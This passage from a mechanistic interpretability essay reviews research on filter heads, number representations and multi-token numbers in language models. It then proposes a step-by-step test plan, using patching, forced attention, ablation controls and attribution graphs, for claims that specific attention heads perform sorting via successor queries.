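This worked in 86.3% of cases with 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. Inserting the queries of the same number of function-vector heads or token-level induction heads almost never worked. To test whether the model needs the filter heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked those heads' attention from the last position to the list. Accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%. When they did the same to random heads, accuracy was 99.6%.

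The keys carry the items' properties. When Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted the query for "fruit" and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases.

This is the closest known relative of a successor query in a pretrained model. The query encodes what to look for, the keys encode properties of the listed items, and the head retrieves the item that matches. The main difference is that a successor query requires comparing the listed numbers with each other. A model can identify a fruit, or a number larger than 3, without using the rest of the list, but it can't identify the smallest number larger than 3 that way. Small sorting models solve this with attention scores that fall as the numbers get larger. Sen Sharma and colleagues didn't test numerical conditions, so their results don't show whether filter heads can grade items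 this way.

The heads found with object categories worked 83.6% of the time for professions, nearly as often as for object categories, but only 50.4% of the time for nationalities and 4.1% for rhymes. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the heads filter by meaning. If so, alphabetical sorting probably needs other components, because it depends on spelling.

Two of their tasks required the model to choose the first or last of several matching items. These tasks resemble the successor query more closely because the model must filter the list and then choose among the remaining items. Blocking the filter heads reduced accuracy on these tasks to 13.1% and 9.2%, respectively. But the queries from these tasks transferred poorly to other tasks, so they may combine the filter condition with the rule for choosing among the matches. That rule depends on an item's position in the list, whereas sorting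 would need a rule based on its size.

When the request came before the list, inserting the queries had almost no effect. Further patching showed that the model had marked the matching items as it read them and later retrieved the marked item. A sorting prompt usually puts the instruction first too, but the model can't mark the answer to each successor query in advance, because the current number changes at every step. It could still mark how each number compares with the earlier ones, and a test of queries alone might miss this information.

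*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies the order in which a model that processes images and text lists items. The model names matching panels in an image from left to right unless the prompt asks for the reverse. Only 16 of its 1,152 attention heads needed to attend to the instruction for the model to reverse the order. Blocking their attention to it made the model give the next item in left-to-right order in 98.4% of lists, while blocking all the other heads' attention to it never did. A small set of heads can therefore control the direction of a list, but this order depends on the panels' positions, so the model doesn't need to compare values.

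### How models represent the size of a number

A head can grade numbers by size only if its keys contain information about size. Several studies have found such information in models' representations. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, where equal differences take up less space as numbers grow. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), differences in the logarithm explained 55–63% of the variation in distances between number representations, compared with 8–15% for differences in the number of digits. The paper also explains that earlier researchers could read values with linear probes because a smooth logarithmic curve is close to a straight line over a short range.

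*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the activations of Mistral 7B. The probes explained more than 99.8% of the variation on one dataset with both decimal and scientific notation, but only about half in a harder case. The paper notes that the next layer's attention could learn to read this signal through its queries and keys.

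A model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a probe can read. Hanna and colleagues removed the linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' output in GPT-2 small. The probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points, so the model kept most of its performance without that information.

A logarithmic scale would also make some lists hard to sort. If a head's attention score falls in proportion to the logarithm of a number, steeply enough that 10 scores 2 higher than 12, then 10, the correct number, gets about 88% of the attention. With the same slope, 910 scores only 0.024 higher than 912, and the attention splits almost evenly. A model that relied on such a head should make its errors mostly on large numbers that are close together.

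Herbold's results suggest that at least one model doesn't rely on a number's overall size alone. GPT-4o did well on integers between 10,000,000 and 10,001,000, which are almost identical on a logarithmic scale. It probably compared the digits in some way, although nobody has traced how.

### Numbers that span several tokens

Small sorting models give each number its own token, but language models often split a number into several, so comparing two numbers can involve more than one token from each. Some models, including the Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, split numbers into single digits. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32". Hanna and colleagues kept the comparison within one token by supplying the century and asking only for the last two digits.

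Bau Lab's *Max of List* puzzle (April 2026) provides two attention-only models trained to find the largest number in a list. The first has one layer and takes numbers from 0 to 9, each a single token. The second has two layers and takes numbers from 0 to 99, each split into two tokens. Both reached 100% accuracy. Bau Lab's page doesn't include a solution, but we can work out what a solution would have to do.

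When "58" is split into the tokens "5" and "8", the full number is available only at the "8", once an attention head has copied the first digit there. A QK table with one row per token isn't enough to describe how the model compares numbers, because the token "5" stands for fifty in "58" and for five in "45".

If the model writes its answer one digit at a time, at least two algorithms could find the maximum of [47, 52, 58]:

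- It could combine the digits of each number in the first layer, then use the second layer to attend to the largest complete number.
- It could find the largest first digit, write "5", and then choose the largest digit that follows a "5" in the list.

Both algorithms give 58, but they predict different attention patterns when the model writes the first digit. With the first algorithm, the second-layer head attends mainly to the end of "58". With the digit-by-digit algorithm, the head that selects the digit splits its attention between the "5" in "52" and the "5" in "58". The second step of the digit-by-digit algorithm also resembles an induction head biased toward large digits.

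Sorting is harder than finding the maximum, because the model may need the second digits before it can write the first one. If the model has just written 52, the next first digit is 6 for the list [52, 61] but 5 for [52, 58, 61], depending on whether the list has another number in the fifties larger than 52. After writing "5", the model still has to take the 52 into account, or it might write 52 again.

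Once the model has written the first token of a number, copying may be enough to finish it. In [47, 52, 61], only one number starts with "6", so an induction head can supply the "1". Ablating that head could ruin the sorted list even though the head does not help decide the order.

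## A test plan for a sorting claim in a large model

Nobody seems to have tested a sorting claim in a pretrained language model, so this plan is a proposal, but its steps come from published methods. It tests the claim that, at each output step, a named set of attention heads in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last output and copies it.

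For the sorting claim to be true, the heads' queries must carry the last output, their keys must carry the sizes of the listed numbers, and their OV circuits must copy. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, so a negative result usually doesn't rule out a weaker claim.

### Rival hypotheses and an input that separates them

As long as the answer so far is correct, most sorting rules agree on the next number. To separate them, the investigator writes the beginning of the answer and puts a wrong number in it. For the list [12, 47, 30, 85] with the forced outputs 12, 50:

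- a successor query predicts 85
- a model that computes the third-smallest number predicts 47
- a model that looks for the smallest number not yet used predicts 30

This list is too short to exclude some cruder rules. For instance, 85 is also the largest number, the last item and the only number above 50. With a list of ten numbers, each rule can lead to a different answer. The table uses [77, 48, 85, 12, 66, 30, 62, 91, 41, 70], again with the forced outputs 12, 50.

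| Rule | Next output |
|---|---|
| Smallest listed number above the last output | 62 |
| Third-smallest number | 41 |
| Smallest number not yet used | 30 |
| Number closest to the last output | 48 |
| First item in the list above the last output | 77 |
| Largest number | 91 |
| Third item in the list | 85 |
| Item after 12 in the list | 66 |
| Last item in the list | 70 |
| Last output plus one | 51 |

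The model may react oddly to 50 because it isn't in the list. A second version with the forced outputs 12, 48 avoids this by skipping 30 and 41 instead. The successor query still predicts 62, and the two main rivals still predict 41 and 30.

If the model usually outputs 41 or 30, its outputs alone show that the claim is false for these prompts. The model might still use a successor query when the answer so far is correct and switch to another rule when it detects a mistake. That weaker claim would need evidence from correct prefixes, where only interventions can distinguish the rules.

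### Fixing the range and the measure in advance

Before looking at any heads, the investigator should write down which inputs the claim covers. A reasonable start is to have the model sort lists of four to ten distinct numbers from 10 to 99 into ascending order, with one prompt wording and no written reasoning before the answer. Each number should be a single token, so that the test doesn't also depend on how the model combines digits.

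Punctuation makes this task different from the one in small sorting models. After "12, 50," the model predicts the next number from the comma or the space, not from the 50. An earlier head must bring the 50 to that position, so a successor query in a language model takes at least two steps of attention.

The investigator could use interchange accuracy as the main measure, but should choose a pass mark in advance, such as 80%, and use separate lists for choosing heads and testing them. With 400 test prompts, the standard error of a rate near 80% is two percentage points. If the model can't sort some lists even without an intervention, the report should state what share of the lists these are instead of leaving them out without saying so.

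A score of 60% would count against the "at each output step" part of the claim. It would still support the weaker claim that the heads contribute on some lists, and the next task would be to find out which ones. If the score is high for lists of four numbers and low for lists of ten, the claim holds for a narrower range of list lengths.

### Finding candidate heads

At the last position of each forced prompt, the investigator records how much attention every head gives to the successor and to each rival's answer. The investigator then uses path patching to find which of the heads that favour the successor affect the output.

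The scan should include the punctuation after each number, because a model may store information there. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word "a" in a text about Zambia. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that word. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

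The investigator should also vary the last output over the whole range. For the ten-number list, the claim predicts that as the last output goes from 10 to 90, attention will move in steps from 12 to 30 to 41 and so on up to 91. A sweep like this can reveal limits that a few examples would miss. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Everything they had seen suggested that it covered 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

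The same head also links the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The claim should therefore cover only what the heads do in sorting prompts, and calling them "sorting heads" would need evidence from ordinary text.

If no head's attention follows the staircase, the simple form of the claim is false. The model could still compute the successor in its MLP layers, as GPT-2 small does when it gives later years higher probability, or split the selection among several heads that each show only part of the pattern.

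### When many heads share one function

According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a model spreads one function over several heads and uses each head for several functions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into learned units and reports that about 25% of these units were spread over more than one head. It notes that successor heads also copy tokens and show greater-than behaviour. A scan on sorting prompts might pick out a successor head because of any of these behaviours.

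In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature in the replacement could use any mixture of the original heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Other experiments suggested that attention features also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

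The clearest example of a mechanism spread across heads comes from a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split its weight matrices into simple pieces that can extend over all the heads in a layer. One head looked like an ordinary previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention one step back. But removing a single piece of the query weights greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of that layer that had attended to them strongly, so naming only the one head would have described only part of the mechanism.

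The investigator should therefore test sets of heads. One way is to rank the candidates on the first group of lists, intervene on the top one, two, four, eight and so on, and plot interchange accuracy against the size of the set. In a model with 1,024 heads, a claim about ten of them is specific. If the interventions work only with several hundred heads, the claim about named heads has failed, but the model may still carry out a successor query by distributing it across many heads.

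A unit smaller than the head may describe such a case better. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, present methods to find the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the shared query-key space into interpretable components, and applies this to categories and to the binding of related items in language models. Neither abstract mentions numerical order. If either method found a component for the size of a number, the investigator could patch that component alone, but would need to check that the patch doesn't work through a normally dormant route.

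### What attribution graphs can add

An attribution graph maps how information reaches a model's output on one prompt. Researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025, using a replacement model in which transcoders stand in for the MLP layers. A transcoder is a separately trained network that predicts MLP outputs from a small number of active features, many of which are interpretable. The graph's nodes are features, input tokens and possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another.

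The first graphs treated attention patterns as fixed. For the ten-number list, such a graph might show that the listed 62 raised the output 62, but it would not explain why the heads attended to 62 instead of 66. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts. They write the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features, which splits the attention score into one term for each pair:

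$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; \mathbf{f}_i W_Q W_K^\top \mathbf{f}_j^\top + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of feature $i$ at the query position and feature $j$ at the key position, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ and $\mathbf{f}_j$ are their directions. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge.

One score can't explain an attention pattern, because the listed numbers compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for this competition by hand. To test a sorting claim, the investigator could subtract the terms for 66 from those for 62 to see which pairs of features put 62 ahead. If the claim is right, these pairs should link the size of the last output to the size of the listed number. If 62 is ahead because of other pairs, such as ones that generally favor one place in the list, the heads may still copy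 the answer without comparing sizes.

Kamath and colleagues tried their method on a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally" after a second "Aunt". The relevant heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", only where the chosen heads computed their attention, the model named other aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so later heads had probably been compensating. Even simple induction can involve many heads in a large model.

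A task with a known mechanism is a harder test of the graphs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a graph for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where Hanna and colleagues had already traced the comparison to MLP layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The graph led to features that promote later years, which agrees with the earlier account. But the feature with the most influence on the output "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the start year was. Another feature contributed only when the start year ended in 11, and a third promoted small numbers.

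Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, which may explain why some were so narrow. The replacement model also had a token accuracy of only 59%. Researchers can add its errors back so that it gives the original model's output on a particular prompt, but this correction forces the outputs to match, so the match isn't evidence that the internal steps are the same. If a sorting graph contained a feature that seemed to link only 50 with 62, the original model might still have a general successor query that the replacement model had split into special cases.

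Another option is to simplify the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its attention becomes sparse. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, versus more than forty in the ordinary model. Over ten graphs from four tasks, including greater-than, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to reach 90%. But the extra training may have changed the mechanism as well as simplified it, so a sorting circuit found this way is only a hypothesis about the original model.

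Bushnaq and colleagues raise two further problems. An attribution graph shows how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the output from the graph alone. Gradient-based attributions also underestimate the effect of removing an input when the softmax is saturated. If a head gives 99% of its attention to 62, a small change in the score for 62 moves the attention about 25 times less than it would at 50%. The head's query may therefore appear less important when the head selects the successor more decisively.

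For these reasons, an investigator can use a graph to find heads and features to test, but has to intervene on the original model to support or refute the claim.

### Patching the last output, the items and their order

To test whether the heads use the last output, the investigator needs a second prompt, such as the list [38, 14, 59, 87, 22, 71, 73, 44, 19, 67] with the forced outputs 14, 80, for which the successor is 87. The investigator runs the model on this prompt and records the residual stream at the last position, just before the layer with the first candidate head. They then insert the recording at the same point in the run on the original list with the outputs 12, 50.

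| What the patch carries | Next output |
|---|---|
| The last output, 80 | 85 |
| The finished answer, 87 | 87 |
| The answer's place in the list, fourth | 12 |
| The answer's rank, tenth-smallest | 91 |
| Nothing that affects the choice | 62 |

The investigator then repeats the experiment, patching only the candidate heads' queries. If the claim is true, the answer should be 85 both times. If it is 85 only when the investigator patches the whole residual stream, the model uses the last output, but other heads must be reading it. If the answer stays at 62 both times, later heads may have read the 50 again from its own position, so it is worth patching that position too before rejecting the claim.

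The listed numbers need a separate test, in which only the candidate heads' keys change. The investigator runs the model on a copy of the original list with 55 in place of 91, and records these heads' keys at that position. They then insert the keys into the original run without changing the values. The item now has the key for 55, the smallest number above 50, but still has the value for 91, so the claim predicts that the model will output 91. If the model still outputs 62, these heads don't select by size through their keys. They might only copy an item that earlier components have marked.

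The query should not depend on the order of the list. To check this, the investigator moves 62 to the front of the list, records the candidate heads' queries and inserts them into the original run. If the claim is right, the output should remain 62. If the queries instead specify a position in the list, the output should change to 77, the first item in the original list. In that case, other components choose the number and these heads only retrieve it by position, which is a weaker claim.

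### Forcing attention

The next step tests copying separately from selection. At the last position, the investigator forces all the candidate heads to attend only to one chosen item. If the heads copy and the model relies on them, the model should output that item, whether it is 91 or 30.

If this worked for 91 but not for 30, later components would seem to filter out numbers below the last output, which means that the heads supply candidates and something else does part of the comparison. An output of 92 would suggest that successor heads are involved. If the answer remains 62 whatever the heads attend to, the claim that they supply it is false, and their attention may only reflect a result computed elsewhere in the model.

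The investigator can also split the attention equally between 62 and 66. If the heads only copy, the two numbers should have similar logits. A clearly higher logit for 62 would point either to later components or to OV circuits that favour smaller neighbours, as in McDougall's sorting model.

The investigator should run each version twice, once normally and once with the attention of all other heads frozen. If forcing works only in the frozen run, other heads probably compensate in the normal one. Results should be reported for each gap size, because Gatmiry and colleagues found that the first layer's attention lost direct control of the output as the gap grew.

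### Keeping only the proposed circuit

The earlier tests left the rest of the model intact, so it could have contributed to the result. To test whether the proposed circuit is enough on its own, the investigator replaces all activations outside it with activations from other lists of the same length and format. The circuit has to include the heads that bring the most recent output to the final position, as well as those that select and copy.

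MLP layers are the difficult part, so the investigator should keep them in three different ways:

1. Keep all the MLP layers.
2. Keep only those that come before the last candidate head.
3. Keep none except the first, which often acts as part of the embedding.

If the circuit works only with all the MLP layers, the claim must change to "these heads narrow down the candidates and later MLP layers choose". If it works in the second version but not in the third, the heads may select the number using information that MLP layers computed. Something like this happens in most of the two-stage sorting models that Gatmiry and colleagues examined. In 13 of these models, accuracy fell by at most 0.05% when the second attention layer could read only the output of the first MLP layer.

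If the circuit fails even with every MLP layer in place, it is incomplete. The heads might still be necessary, which the investigator can test by ablating them in the full model.

### Comparing with matched random heads

Removing any group of heads can disrupt a model, so the ablation needs a control. The investigator draws 99 random sets of heads that match the candidates in number per layer and are similar in output size and total attention to the list. If the candidates were no different from the random sets, removing the candidates would do the most damage only about once in a hundred times. If several random sets do as much damage when removed, the ablation gives no evidence that the model specifically needs the candidates.

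A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the heads are unnecessary, because other heads may compensate. Gatmiry and colleagues found that in sorting models with up to three heads per layer, every head was needed in the layers the model used. Heads that could be removed without loss were more common in models with four or eight heads per layer. Language models usually have many more heads per layer, so the investigator should ablate likely backups together with the candidates.

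The control task is to repeat the list in its original order, which requires copying but no comparison of sizes. If ablating the candidate heads harms performance on this task as much as on sorting, they are probably general copying heads. The result would then support only the claim that the model relies on them to write out the listed numbers, whatever the order.

### Changing the lists and the order

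The remaining tests show how far the claim extends beyond the original range.

| Change | Example | Next output under the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | [64, 61, 60, 63] after 60, 61 | 63 |
| Duplicates | [30, 85, 12, 30] after 12, 30 | 85 |
| Longer lists | 40 distinct numbers | The next larger number |
| Descending order | The ten-number list after 91, 61 | 48, if the comparison reverses |
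| Words | [pear, fig, plum, kiwi, lime] after fig, mango | pear, if the rule extends to the alphabet |

To test small gaps, Gatmiry and colleagues put a run of consecutive numbers into an otherwise random list and scored only the predictions inside the run, so that easy queries elsewhere would not hide the errors. In a language model, the run should have a number missing, as in the table, because a successor head could complete an unbroken run by adding one each time. If the candidates fail only on this test, the results still support the claim for larger gaps.

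If the model correctly sorts a list with duplicate numbers, that counts against the claim as a complete account of how it sorts. After the first 30, the model should output the second 30, but a successor query selects the next larger number, 85. The candidate heads could still use successor queries when the numbers are distinct.

Longer lists also have smaller gaps, so the investigator has to separate the two effects. For $K$ numbers drawn from $N$ possible values, the mean gap is

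$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

Ten numbers from 10 to 99 have a mean gap of about 8.3, while forty have one of about 2.2. To change the length but keep the mean gap at about 8.3, one could compare ten numbers from 100 to 189 with forty from 100 to 438. This works if the tokenizer also gives each three-digit number one token. If accuracy falls in this comparison, length itself is a problem, and the claim should state a maximum length.

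Prompts that ask for descending order, or that list words instead of numbers, test how general the heads are. If the same heads find the largest listed number below the last output when the order is descending, their queries probably encode the direction as well as the number. If different heads do this, the original claim is still true for ascending lists. Similarly, if the heads fail on words, the claim is limited to numbers but not refuted.

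### Repeating the test on other models

Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so the investigator has to find new candidate heads in a second model and repeat the patches, the forced attention and the circuit test with the same pass mark. Ideally, the models come from different families and include more than one size, because a change in width or training can lead to a different sorting algorithm.

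A deeper model may also not work the same way as a shallow one, even when both learned the same task. Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer sorting models and found four types of solution, which needed the first one, two, three or all four attention layers. In a brief look at these deeper models, they found no clear division of work by gap size like the one in two-layer models, and the set of candidate numbers did not shrink from layer to layer.

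If a second model gives the same answers on the forced prompts but fails the patching tests, the claim remains true only of the first model. If the patches carry the last output in both models but the selecting components differ, the claim that the model uses a successor query applies to both, but the claim about attention heads has to be made separately for each.
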